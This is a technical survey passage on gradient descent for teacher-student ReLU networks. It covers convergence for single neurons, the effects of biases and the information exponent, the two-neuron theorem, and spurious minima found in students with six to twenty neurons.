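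If a trainable output weight $a$ starts with the right sign, it changes the speed of learning but not the result. Gradient flow keeps $\delta=a^2-\|w\|^2$ constant. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, writes the dynamics in terms of the product $q=a\|w\|$ and the angle, and proves convergence to the teacher for every $\delta$ when $q>0$ and $w$ is not exactly aligned with or opposite to $v$. For a given error, the direction turns at a rate proportional to $a/\|w\|$. A neuron with $q=1$ and $\delta=10$ therefore turns about 102 times as fast as one with $q=1$ and $\delta=-10$, although both compute the same function. When the teacher's output weight is positive and $\delta>0$, a student that starts with $a<0$ cannot learn the teacher, because $a^2$ never falls below $\delta$ and $a$ therefore cannot change sign.

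### Other inputs and activations

Part of this argument does not need Gaussian inputs. For any activation,

$$\nabla L\cdot(w-v)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(w\cdot x)-\sigma(v\cdot x))\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot x-v\cdot x)\big].$$

If $\sigma$ is nondecreasing, the first and last factors never have opposite signs and the middle one is never negative. Every input's contribution is therefore nonnegative, so gradient flow never moves $w$ further from $v$, whatever the input distribution. This does not guarantee convergence, because the contributions could all be zero while $w$ is still far from $v$.

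This cannot happen if the activation's slope is always at least some $\gamma>0$. The expression is then at least $\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[((w-v)\cdot x)^2] \ge \gamma^2\lambda\|w-v\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. If $\lambda>0$, this is one-point strong convexity on the whole space. Yehudai and Shamir prove that gradient descent then converges linearly from every starting point, provided the slope is also bounded above, the inputs are bounded and the step size is small enough.

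Because the slope of a ReLU is zero for negative inputs, training almost always fails for some input distributions. Yehudai and Shamir let the input be one of $d$ vectors, where the $i$-th vector has 1 or −1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The loss then splits into $d$ one-weight ReLU losses, one for each weight, and a weight that starts with the wrong sign never moves. If the weights start independently at random, the signs of the inputs can be chosen so that each weight has probability at least 1/2 of starting with the wrong sign. Then, with probability exponentially close to 1, at least a quarter of the weights get stuck, and the loss stays at least a quarter of that of a network that always outputs zero.

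A distribution with enough spread avoids the problem. Yehudai and Shamir require that, when the inputs are projected onto any plane through the origin, the density is at least $\beta$ at every point within distance $\alpha$ of the origin. The activation must be non-decreasing, with slope at least $\gamma$ between 0 and $2\alpha$. If $\|w\|\le2$ and the angle between $w$ and $v$ is at most $\pi-\epsilon$, then

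$$\nabla L\cdot(w-v)\ge\frac{\alpha^4\beta\gamma^2}{8\sqrt2}\,\sin^3\!\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{4}\Big)\,\|w-v\|^2.$$

The proof uses only inputs that activate both neurons and lie within distance $\alpha$ of the origin. The wedge containing these inputs narrows as the angle grows, so the bound weakens near the opposite ray.

A proof that uses the inequality must also show that training stays in the region where it holds. Training does stay there if $\|w-v\|<1$ at the start, because the distance never increases and the unit ball around $v$ contains neither the origin nor any vector at an obtuse angle to $v$. A very short random vector lies in this ball with probability close to ½, so the guarantee for general distributions holds with about that probability. For ReLU neurons and rotation-invariant distributions, the angle never increases under gradient flow, as in the Gaussian case, and the guarantee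 then covers a standard random start with probability exponentially close to 1. The constants are loose. For Gaussian inputs and a perpendicular start, the theorem guarantees that the squared distance shrinks at a rate of about 0.0002 at best, while the exact equations show that $\tan(\theta/2)$ shrinks at a rate of at least 0.25.

The angle can increase when the distribution is not symmetric. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent on two-dimensional Gaussian inputs centred at $(0,1)$, with $v=(1,0)$ and three starting points. The angle grew at first, but every run reached the teacher.

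Gaussian inputs are not enough if the activation can decrease. For a periodic activation that oscillates fast enough, the gradient at a typical $w$ is almost the same for every teacher direction, and even exponentially small errors in the gradient hide the difference.

### Adding a bias and label noise

A bias $b$ is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and because that input does not vary, the spread condition fails. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that the loss can then have critical points other than the teacher. Suppose that the density of the inputs is at least some positive constant on their support, and that no input is longer than $c$. A ReLU neuron with $b\le-c\|w\|$ outputs zero on every input, so its gradient is zero. Such weights form a cone of positive volume, where the loss equals $L(0)$, its value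 when all weights are zero. Every critical point other than the teacher lies in this cone, leaving aside the origin, where the gradient depends on the convention for the ReLU's slope at zero.

A random start can land in the cone. If all weights, including the bias, start uniformly between −1 and 1 and the inputs are uniform in a ball of radius $\epsilon$, then with probability at least $\tfrac12-\epsilon\sqrt d$ gradient descent never moves. With $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that probability is at least 40%. Starting with zero bias is safer, but it can still fail if the teacher has a very negative bias. Vardi and colleagues consider a teacher that is active only on a thin cap at the edge of the ball. With probability close to ½, no input activates both the student and the teacher, so the student's gradient contains no information about the teacher's direction. The student then ends with loss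 $L(0)$, which is tiny because the teacher almost always outputs zero.

The structure of the bad region also suggests a way to avoid it. Since all of it has loss $L(0)$, gradient descent that starts below this level, and takes steps small enough that the loss never rises, cannot enter it. Vardi and colleagues prove linear convergence to the teacher from any such start if the inputs are bounded and not too concentrated in any direction. A short weight vector with zero bias usually meets the condition, because its loss is

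$$L(w)=L(0)-\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(v\cdot x)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)^2].$$

As $w$ gets shorter, the last term shrinks quadratically and the middle term only linearly, so a short enough initial $w$ has loss below $L(0)$ whenever the two neurons are active together often enough. If the teacher's bias is not too negative, this holds with probability exponentially close to 1. The same argument works without a bias, and raises the probability of success for inputs without rotational symmetry from about ½ to nearly 1.

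Gaussian inputs have no maximum length, so the region is not perfectly flat, but the gradient there is exponentially small. A neuron with a unit weight vector and a bias of −5 is active on about 3 in 10 million inputs.

Label noise that is independent of the input and has mean zero adds a constant to the population squared loss, which leaves the gradient unchanged, so all the results above for the population loss still hold. Arbitrary label errors are more harmful, but Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) proved that gradient descent still reaches a loss within a constant factor of the best possible for strictly increasing activations, and a loss proportional to the square root of the best possible for the ReLU.

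### The information exponent

A ReLU neuron is easy to learn partly because even a random student neuron is clearly correlated with it. Other activations give a much weaker signal. When a teacher $f(v\cdot x)$ and a student $f(w\cdot x)$ have the same activation $f$, unit weight vectors and Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the overlap $m=w\cdot v$.

The Hermite polynomials are the natural tool for this. The first four are

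$$h_0=1,\quad h_1=z,\quad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

Under a Gaussian distribution the average product of two different Hermite polynomials is zero, and each has average square 1. Every $f$ with a finite average square is a sum $u_0h_0+u_1h_1+u_2h_2+\dots$ with $u_j=\mathbb{E}[f(z)h_j(z)]$. For unit vectors, $\mathbb{E}[h_i(w\cdot x)\,h_j(v\cdot x)]$ equals $m^j$ if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so

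$$L(m)=\sum_{j\ge1}u_j^2\,(1-m^j).$$

For the ReLU, the formula for $k$ gives the same coefficients. Expanding it in powers of $m=\cos\theta$ gives $\tfrac1{2\pi}+\tfrac m4+\tfrac{m^2}{4\pi}+\dots$, so $u_1^2=\tfrac14$ and $u_2^2=\tfrac1{4\pi}$.

The information exponent is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $u_j\ne0$. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced it to measure how flat the loss is where training starts, in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an overlap $m$ of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.01 for $d=10{,}000$. With information exponent $j$, the slope of the loss at this overlap is about $-j\,u_j^2\,m^{j-1}$. Without the factor $j\,u_j^2$, the size of the slope is 1 for exponent 1, 0.01 for exponent 2 and 0.0001 for exponent 3.

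Ben Arous and colleagues study online gradient descent, which uses each example for only one step and rescales $w$ to length 1 after every step. A rough calculation gives their sample counts. With step size $\eta/d$, the signal increases $m$ by about $(\eta/d)\,m^{j-1}$ per step, so for $j\ge3$, growing from $m=1/\sqrt d$ takes about $T=d^{j/2}/\eta$ steps. The noise changes $m$ by about $\eta/d$ per step in a random direction, which adds up to about $\eta\sqrt T/d$ over $T$ steps. This must stay below the starting overlap $1/\sqrt d$, so $\eta$ can be at most about $\sqrt{d/T}$. Substituting this largest $\eta$ into the expression for $T$ gives $T\approx d^{\,j-1}$.

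| Activation of the teacher | Information exponent | Examples for online gradient descent, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid, $z^3$ | 1 | $d$ |
| $z^2$, $\lvert z\rvert$ | 2 | $d$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^2$ |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | $d^3$ |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these numbers are sufficient and, for suitable step sizes, necessary. Their theorems assume that training starts with positive overlap. If the exponent is odd and at least 3, training that starts with negative overlap drifts towards zero overlap, where the signal vanishes.

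Subtracting $3z$ from $z^3$ thus raises the requirement in 1,000 dimensions from thousands of examples to about a million. Almost all of these examples are used to find a direction with a clear overlap. After that, about $d$ more are enough for any exponent, up to a constant factor. In simulations with $d=3{,}000$, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples for $z^3-3z$ from random starts, but 1.5 million from starts with $m=0.5$.

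The information exponent gives the degree of the first non-zero coefficient, not its size. For example, the activation $\cos(5z)$ has information exponent 2, but $u_2^2$ is about $4\times10^{-9}$, so the signal is negligible at any realistic sample size.

If the student's activation differs from the teacher's, the products of their coefficients, which can be zero or negative, replace the squares $u_j^2$. For example, a linear student gets no signal from the teacher $z^2-1$. Ben Arous and colleagues also give a mismatched pair whose loss is $m^4-m^2$ plus a constant. Gradient descent quickly reaches a positive overlap but stops at $m=1/\sqrt2$.

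### Learning with fewer examples

Online gradient descent on the squared loss needs about $d^{\,j-1}$ examples, but later algorithms need far fewer. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) proved that averaging the loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights strengthens the signal enough to reduce the count to about $d^{j/2}$. For $j=3$ and $d=1{,}000$, this reduces the count from a million to about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method that uses the labels only through averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$ does substantially better.

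Transforming the labels gets around this barrier. Suppose that $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=v\cdot x$. The average of $yz$ is zero, but the average of $y^3z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^{10}-9z^8+27z^6-27z^4\big]=945-945+405-81=324.$$

So $y^3$, as a function of $z$, has information exponent 1. The average of $y^3x$ over $N$ examples points along $v$, with an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N}$, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to find the direction. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent $s$ as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. If $s>2$, statistical-query algorithms need about $d^{s/2}$ examples, and some activations have a large $s$. For polynomials, $s$ is at most 2, and a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ is enough.

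Gradient descent can implicitly transform the labels when it reuses examples. A gradient step on an example shifts the student's value of $w\cdot x$ on that example by an amount that depends on $y$. A second step on the same example passes this shifted value through the nonlinear $\sigma'$, so the update contains nonlinear functions of $y$. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) used this to prove that a shallow network trained by gradient descent with reused batches can learn any fixed polynomial of one hidden direction from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

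One exponent is not enough for targets with several hidden directions. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers the sum of two ReLU neurons with unit weight vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$. The linear part of this target depends only on $v_1+v_2$, so a student network can learn that direction immediately. The difference $v_1-v_2$, which separates the neurons, first appears at degree 2. The paper therefore assigns the target a leap exponent of 2, the largest jump in degree needed to reveal a new direction. Many recent analyses avoid such mixtures by removing the low-degree part of the target or by transforming the labels.

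### From unlimited data to a training set

The exact formulas above all describe the population loss. For the empirical loss to inherit a benign landscape, its gradients must be close to those of the population loss, as well as its values. For example, $u^2+0.01\sin(100u)$ is always within 0.01 of $u^2$, but its slope is $2u+\cos(100u)$, and it has about 16 local minima between −½ and ½.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, prove that for smooth losses the empirical gradient and Hessian are close to their population counterparts everywhere in a ball of fixed radius in the space of the model's $p$ weights. They assume that the gradient and Hessian vary across examples with light enough tails, and that the Hessian changes smoothly with the weights. If the number of examples $N$ is at least a constant times $p\log p$, then with high probability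 the empirical and population gradients differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{p\log N/N}$ throughout the ball, and so do the Hessians. The factor $p$ comes from covering the ball with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $p$, while the probability of a large error at any one point falls exponentially with $N$.

Suppose that the population gradient has length above $\varepsilon$ except near critical points, where every eigenvalue of the Hessian has absolute value at least $\eta$. With enough examples, the empirical gradient is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the population gradient, and the empirical Hessian is within $\eta/2$ of the population Hessian. The empirical loss then has no critical points where the population gradient is longer than $\varepsilon$. Near each population critical point it has exactly one critical point, which has the same number of negative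 Hessian eigenvalues and is therefore of the same type, such as a minimum or a saddle.

Mei and colleagues apply this to a single neuron with a smooth, strictly increasing activation such as the sigmoid. Each label is 0 or 1, and the neuron with the true weights gives the probability that it is 1. Given at least a constant times $d\log d$ examples, the empirical squared loss has one local minimum in the ball. Gradient descent converges to it linearly from any start in a large region around the true weights, at a rate that does not depend on $d$ or $N$. The distance from the minimum to the true weights is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d\log N/N}$. Auer and colleagues constructed data sets on which the same kind of neuron can have exponentially many local minima, but a large enough random sample rules this out, even though the labels are noisy.

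The theorem does not cover ReLU neurons, because the gradient of their empirical loss jumps at the creases, but some features of the ReLU landscape can be checked directly. Gradient descent cannot move a neuron without a bias if its initial weights $w$ make $w\cdot x_j$ negative for every training input $x_j$. This can happen only if all the inputs lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. By Wendel's theorem, the probability that $N$ Gaussian inputs lie on one side of such a hyperplane is ½ when $N=2d$. It is below $10^{-20}$ when $d=100$ and $N=400$.

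Zimmermann and colleagues transfer a result about ReLU networks by comparing loss values instead of gradients. They consider weights that have the lowest empirical loss within a fixed distance, which is a stronger condition than being a local minimum. Small ripples in the loss cannot create such points, because the bottom of a ripple is lowest only in its immediate neighbourhood. The result covers networks with an added linear term and non-negative output weights, and a teacher whose weight vectors lie in one plane. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher and the sample is accurate enough, they prove that every student in a bounded region that meets the condition fits the training set exactly. A smaller fixed distance requires a more accurate sample.

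## Several neurons at equal width

When a student ReLU neuron is trained to match a teacher ReLU neuron on standard Gaussian inputs, the population loss has no spurious local minima, and gradient flow reaches the teacher from almost every start. With several neurons, each student neuron has to reach a different teacher neuron, but two may move toward the same one. Most results concern a teacher and a student with $k$ ReLU neurons each, no biases, and output weights fixed at 1. For $k=2$, if the teacher's weight vectors are at most 90 degrees apart, the loss has no spurious minima where both student weight vectors are non-zero. Spurious minima exist when the teacher has 6 to 20 neurons with orthonormal weight vectors.

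### Tian's conjecture

Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, used the explicit Gaussian gradient to look for critical points of a two-neuron student. Suppose that both student weight vectors lie in the plane of the teacher's weight vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, which have length 1. For fixed angles, the equations for a critical point are linear in the lengths of the student vectors. Tian solved half of the equations for these lengths and substituted them into the other half. This leaves conditions of the form

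$$S(v_1)+S(v_2)=0,$$

where $S(v)$ depends only on the angles between $v$ and the two student vectors, and between the student vectors themselves. A point where $S(v_1)$ and $S(v_2)$ have the same sign therefore cannot be critical.

Tian conjectured that $S(v)$ is positive when $v$ points between the two student vectors and negative when it points outside them. A search over a grid of 100 million combinations of angles found no counterexample. If the conjecture is true, two students with different directions in the teacher plane cannot form a critical point when both point between the teacher vectors, or when neither does. The argument does not cover the case where exactly one student points between the teacher vectors.

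The name "Tian's conjecture" now covers a broader claim, that the loss for $k=2$ has no spurious local minima. In 2018, Wu, Luo and Lee proved a restricted version in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*, for orthogonal teacher vectors and student vectors constrained to length 1.

### The two-neuron theorem

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved the broader claim for teacher angles $\alpha$ up to 90 degrees, apart from points where a student vector is zero. They show that every other critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, and they list all the saddles. The list involves the bisector, the direction halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$. For orthogonal teacher vectors, their formulas give these values:

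| Student weight vectors | Loss |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ and $v_2$, in either order | 0 |
| both along the bisector, with lengths adding up to 1.511 | 0.089 |
| both opposite to the bisector, with lengths adding up to 0.097 | 0.657 |
| one along the bisector with length 1.511, the other opposite to it with length 0.097 | 0.086 |
| each 0.847 long and tilted 28.9 degrees from the bisector, on opposite sides of the teacher plane | 0.074 |

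For comparison, a student with all-zero weights has a loss of 0.659. The last row of the table requires at least three input dimensions.

The second row is the most important for training, and it is easy to check. If both students point along the bisector and their lengths add up to $r$, the network computes $r$ times a single ReLU neuron of length 1. That neuron makes an angle of 45 degrees with each teacher vector, so its average product with each teacher neuron is about 0.378. The loss is therefore

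$$\tfrac14r^2-0.755\,r+0.659,$$

which is lowest at $r\approx1.511$, where it is about 0.089. At $r=1.511$ a change of length does not help to first order. Neither does a small turn of one student, because the teacher is symmetric about the bisector.

Turning the two students in opposite directions does lower the loss. On inputs perpendicular to the bisector, where both student neurons switch on, the students output zero but one of the teacher neurons is active, so the student network's output is too low. If the students turn apart by equal amounts, their changes cancel on most inputs, leaving a small positive output close to this boundary. The loss falls in proportion to the square of the turn, so the point is a strict saddle.

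The proof of the full theorem starts from the equation that makes the gradient for $w_1$ zero:

$$(\pi-\theta_{11})v_1+(\pi-\theta_{12})v_2+a_1\frac{w_1}{\|w_1\|}-(\pi-\gamma)w_2=0.$$

Here $\theta_{1j}$ is the angle between $w_1$ and $v_j$, $\gamma$ is the angle between the two students, and $a_1$ is a number that depends on the angles and lengths. Swapping the students gives the equation for $w_2$. Three reductions then solve the pair of equations.

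1. **From $d$ dimensions to three.** Take the part of each equation that is perpendicular to the teacher plane. The teacher terms vanish, leaving a linear relation between the perpendicular parts of $w_1$ and $w_2$. These parts therefore lie along one line, and all four vectors fit into a three-dimensional space however large $d$ is.

2. **From three dimensions to two.** Suppose that at least one student lies outside the teacher plane. Write $T_1$ for the first two terms of the equation, which are the teacher's pull on $w_1$, and $T_2$ for the pull on $w_2$. Within the teacher plane, the pull on a student always points closer to the bisector than the student does, unless the student has no component along $v_1-v_2$. The equations force $T_1$ and $T_2$ to have the same direction. They also make $w_2$ a positive multiple of $T_1$ minus a positive multiple of $w_1$, which puts $w_2$ closer to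 the bisector than $T_1$. But $T_2$ must be closer to the bisector than $w_2$, a contradiction. So neither student has a component along $v_1-v_2$, and both lie in the plane spanned by the bisector and one perpendicular direction.

3. **Two planar problems.** In that perpendicular plane, the students must be mirror images of equal length, and the angle between each student and the bisector solves an equation with exactly one root. In the teacher plane, four equations for the students' lengths and angles leave only the global minima and the three arrangements along the bisector.

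Li and colleagues complete the proof by finding a direction of negative curvature at every saddle. Along that direction, the student neurons that lie outside the teacher plane move towards different teacher neurons.

### Collapse and splitting

When training starts from small weights, the saddle on the bisector affects it throughout. While the students are short, they hardly affect each other, and each one's motion depends almost entirely on the teacher. For a single neuron of fixed length, the bisector has the highest correlation with the teacher when the angle between the teacher neurons is at most about 127.5 degrees. Short neurons turn quickly, so both students turn towards the bisector before they have grown much.

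Once both students point along the bisector, their lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$ follow

$$\frac{dr_i}{d\tau}=\tfrac12\big(R-r_1-r_2\big),$$

where $R$ is the total length at the saddle, 1.511 for orthogonal teachers. The sum $r_1+r_2$ approaches $R$ exponentially and is within about 1% of it after 4.6 units of time. The difference $r_1-r_2$ stays constant, so students that start with small and similar lengths both end up about $R/2$ long. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small Gaussian start brings the students as close to this saddle as desired within a bounded time, with a failure probability that is exponentially small in $d$.

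The students then have to separate. Near the saddle, their difference along $v_1-v_2$ grows like $e^{\mu\tau}$ with

$$\mu=\frac{4\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi R},$$

while differences perpendicular to the teacher plane grow at half that rate. The split within the teacher plane therefore tends to win, and one student goes to each teacher neuron. For orthogonal teachers $\mu$ is about 0.60, but for teacher vectors 30 degrees apart it is about 0.17, so similar teacher neurons take much longer to tell apart.

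Gradient flow converges to the teacher from almost every starting point, large or small. The proof by Li and colleagues relies on the saddles being strict, but it also requires showing that student vectors almost never shrink to zero, where the gradient is undefined, and that the path converges to a single point.

This result gives no rate, and the time needed to leave the saddle depends on how far apart the students are at the start. Let $a$ be the initial difference between the students along $v_1-v_2$, and $r$ their average initial length. Under suitable conditions, the time until the students are a small fixed distance from the bisector is

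$$\frac1\mu\ln\frac1a-\ln\frac1r,$$

up to an error that does not grow with $d$. The first term is the time it takes exponential growth at rate $\mu$ to make a difference of size $a$ visible. The second term is a head start. While the neurons are short they turn faster, so the difference has already grown by a factor of roughly $r^{-\mu}$ by the time they reach full length.

For independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, $a$ is about $\sigma$ and $r$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The escape time is then

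$$\Big(\frac1\mu-1\Big)\ln\frac1\sigma+\tfrac12\ln d$$

plus a bounded term. If $\sigma=d^{-\beta}$ for some fixed $\beta>1$, both terms grow like $\log d$. With $\sigma=10^{-4}$, the first term is about 6 units of time for orthogonal teachers and about 45 for teacher vectors 30 degrees apart. Raising $d$ from 100 to 10,000 adds only 2.3 units.

The proof requires the weights to be small compared with $1/d$, and the students to have similar lengths and an initial difference that is not unusually small. Both students must also start with a positive component along the bisector and with components of opposite sign along $v_1-v_2$. The sign conditions alone hold for only one random start in eight. In experiments with $\sigma=10^{-4}$ and ordinary random starts, the escape time still grew in proportion to $\ln d$, with fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55, and the time from the split to the teacher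 hardly depended on $d$. No proof yet covers most random starts.

### Spurious minima from six neurons

Collapse and splitting also occur in wider networks, at least from special initializations. Tian considers an orthonormal teacher of any width and gives student neuron $j$ the weight $x$ along $v_j$ and the weight $y$ along every other teacher vector. If $x>y$, with $x$ in $(0,1]$ and $y$ in $[0,1]$, gradient flow converges to the teacher. If $x=y>0$, the student neurons are identical and converge to a saddle. When the student starts at $x=0.001$ and $y=0$, $y$ first grows and then shrinks, even though every neuron is already aligned with its own teacher neuron.

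Such starts require knowing the teacher. From random starts, wider students often fail, and Safran and Shamir proved that spurious local minima are the cause. Their theorem covers orthonormal teachers and equal-width students for every $k$ from 6 to 20.

The proof begins with a numerical search. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient for every neuron was at most $10^{-9}$ long, and kept the end points whose loss was clearly above zero. An end point $p$ of this kind is only approximately critical, so they had to show that an exact local minimum lies nearby. Suppose that the gradient at $p$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $\lambda>0$, and that the third derivative in any direction is at most $B$ near $p$. Then a step of length $t$ in any direction $u$ satisfies

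$$L(p+tu)\ge L(p)-\varepsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3.$$

The term $-\varepsilon t$ can dominate for very short steps, and the term $-Bt^3/6$ can dominate for long ones. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\lambda^2/B$, the quadratic term outweighs both combined at some distance in between. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of that radius around $p$ than at $p$ itself. The point in the ball where the loss is lowest therefore lies inside the sphere and is a local minimum. The radius needed is only about $2\varepsilon/\lambda$.

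For $k=6$ the smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.0046, and an exact minimum lies within about $10^{-7}$ of $p$. The loss at $p$ is about 0.025, and it cannot fall to zero over such a short distance, so the minimum is spurious.

Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic would leave a gap in the proof, so Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities with arithmetic of guaranteed precision. The smallest eigenvalue was the hardest quantity to bound. They computed the eigenvalues in ordinary arithmetic, then bounded the error with the precise arithmetic. They also checked that the balls around the end points contain no weights at which a neuron is zero or two neurons coincide, because the third derivatives may not exist there.

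The result also holds when the input has more dimensions than there are neurons, because adding zeros to the weight vectors turns a spurious minimum in $k$ dimensions into one in any larger number of dimensions. The teacher vectors need not be exactly orthogonal either, since the spurious minima persist under small changes to the teacher. When $d$ is large, random Gaussian teacher vectors are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so spurious minima exist for almost all such teachers.

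To see how often training ends at these minima, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each width. They used a step size of 0.1 and drew each initial weight from a Gaussian with variance $1/k$.

| Neurons in teacher and student | Runs that ended at a spurious minimum | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 |
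| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.033 |

With fewer than six neurons, every run seemed to converge to a global minimum. For widths 3 to 5, the evidence that the landscape is benign is experimental, not a proof. The rapid rise in failures suggests that almost every run would get stuck at larger widths, although the theorem only covers widths up to 20.

The trapped students are close to the teacher. A constant equal to the teacher's average output has a loss of about 1.02 for $k=6$ and 3.41 for $k=20$, so the trapped students leave about 2.5% and 1% of the teacher's variance unexplained. In the $k=6$ example, five of the six neurons nearly match a teacher neuron. A student with a spare neuron gets trapped much less often.

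### How the teacher's geometry matters

In the experiments by Sandbrink and colleagues, teachers whose neurons point in very different directions were easier to learn than teachers whose neurons share a narrow cone. The teachers had 2 to 16 neurons and the inputs 2 to 16 dimensions, and the students trained all weights and biases on finite data. Direction was not the only difference between the three types of teacher, listed here in their usual order from easiest to hardest:

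- spread-out teachers, whose weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, with output weight 1 for half of the neurons and −1 for the other half;
- standard teachers, with random Gaussian weight vectors, random output signs and no biases;
- narrow teachers, whose weight vectors all lie in a cone of angle $\pi/8$, with different biases and every output weight equal to 1.

To separate the effect of direction from that of sign, the researchers also tested spread-out teachers with equal output signs and narrow teachers with mixed signs. Neither kind was much easier to learn than the original narrow teachers, so a teacher seems to need both varied directions and varied signs to be easy to learn.

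The two changes led to different failures. Teachers with equal signs tended to drive student neurons out of bounds, meaning that all the data lay on one side of a neuron's kink. Teachers with mixed signs more often led to spurious minima where every kink still lay within the data.

In the two-neuron theorem, which assumes unlimited Gaussian data and no biases, two teacher neurons with equal output signs are the benign case. With finite data and ordinary gradient flow, however, such teachers were slightly harder to learn than teachers with opposite signs. Sandbrink and colleagues attribute the difference to out-of-bounds neurons, which cannot arise with unlimited Gaussian data. The slow splitting when the angle between the teacher neurons is small is consistent with their ranking, but in the population model it only delays success.

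Learning the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly raised the success rate, because fewer neurons went out of bounds. The opposite change lowered it. Switching to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did not help. The initial similarity between student and teacher predicted success better than chance. It also predicted which runs would lose neurons out of bounds, but it was almost useless for predicting spurious minima within the data.

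### A linear target with both layers trained

A linear function is also a two-neuron ReLU teacher, because

$$u\cdot x=\max(0,u\cdot x)-\max(0,-u\cdot x).$$

Its weight vectors point in opposite directions and its output weights have opposite signs, so the theorem for angles up to 90 degrees does not apply. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, analyse a student with two ReLU neurons that trains both layers on this target. The student computes

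$$a_1\max(0,w_1\cdot x)-a_2\max(0,w_2\cdot x),$$

and the analysis starts with $a_1$ and $a_2$ positive.

The population loss has a global minimum where $a_1w_1=u$ and $a_2w_2=-u$. Its other critical points with positive $a_1$ and $a_2$ satisfy

$$a_1w_1=(c+1)u,\qquad a_2w_2=cu,$$

with $c>0$ or $c<-1$. Take $c>0$. Both neurons then point along $u$, and together they compute $\max(0,u\cdot x)$. That is correct on every input with $u\cdot x>0$. All the errors occur on the other half of the inputs, where both neurons are off and have zero gradient. The loss is $\tfrac14\|u\|^2$ at every such point, half the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

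These points are non-strict saddles. Turning both neurons slightly, so that their changes cancel on inputs where both are active, lowers the loss only in proportion to the cube of the turning angle. The Hessian therefore has no negative eigenvalue, and the theorem that gradient descent avoids strict saddles does not apply. In an experiment with fixed output weights, gradient descent ended at one of these saddles when the weight vectors started near $1.5u$, but reached the global minimum from a small random start.

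Tinaz and colleagues prove that small random starts succeed when the output weights have the correct signs. They draw $a_1$ and $a_2$ as random positive numbers about as large as the lengths of $w_1$ and $w_2$. During training, the hidden vectors first align with $u$ and $-u$, then both layers grow while staying aligned, and finally the products $a_1w_1$ and $a_2w_2$ converge linearly to their targets. The number of steps needed to reach linear convergence grows only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink. The probability of failure is exponentially small in $d$.

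This result covers a finite training set, unlike the two-neuron theorem for positive output weights. A number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough, and no smaller order would work. Gradient descent uses the same examples at every step, so the weights come to depend on them, and bounding the sampling error at one fixed set of weights would not suffice. The proof instead bounds the error along the entire path of gradient descent, and the bound tightens as the weights approach the solution.

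The assumption about signs is essential. If both output weights are positive, the student cannot output a negative number, and its best approximation to $u\cdot x$ is $\max(0,u\cdot x)$, with loss $\tfrac14\|u\|^2$. When Tinaz and colleagues drew the signs at random, runs got stuck only if the two signs were equal, as they are in half of all starts.

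## Symmetry and the exact form of the bad minima

The computer-assisted proof by Safran and Shamir gives the weights of their spurious minima to many digits but does not explain them. With an orthonormal teacher and a student network as wide as the teacher, finding a critical point means solving 36 equations for 6 neurons and 400 for 20, with as many unknowns as equations. Every equation involves the angles between neurons. Symmetry reduces the system to five or six equations at any width.

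### Permutations that leave the loss unchanged

Let the teacher's weight vectors be the coordinate directions, so that it computes $\max(0,x_1)+\dots+\max(0,x_k)$. Write the student's weights as a $k\times k$ matrix $W$, with one row per neuron and one column per input coordinate. Swapping two rows only reorders the student's neurons. Swapping two columns has the same effect on the student as swapping two input coordinates. That changes neither the teacher's sum nor the Gaussian distribution, so the loss stays the same. For any permutation matrices $P$ and $Q$,

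$$L(PWQ^\top)=L(W).$$

The permutations among these that leave $W$ unchanged form its symmetry group. The identity matrix, at which the student equals the teacher, does not change when the same permutation is applied to its rows and columns.

The gradient at a symmetric point has the same symmetry. For example, if a function of two variables satisfies $g(u,v)=g(v,u)$, its partial derivatives are equal wherever $u=v$, so gradient descent that starts on this line stays on it. For the network, differentiating the identity above gives $\nabla L(PWQ^\top)=P\,\nabla L(W)\,Q^\top$. If $PWQ^\top=W$, any entries that this symmetry makes equal in $W$ are therefore also equal in the gradient at $W$.

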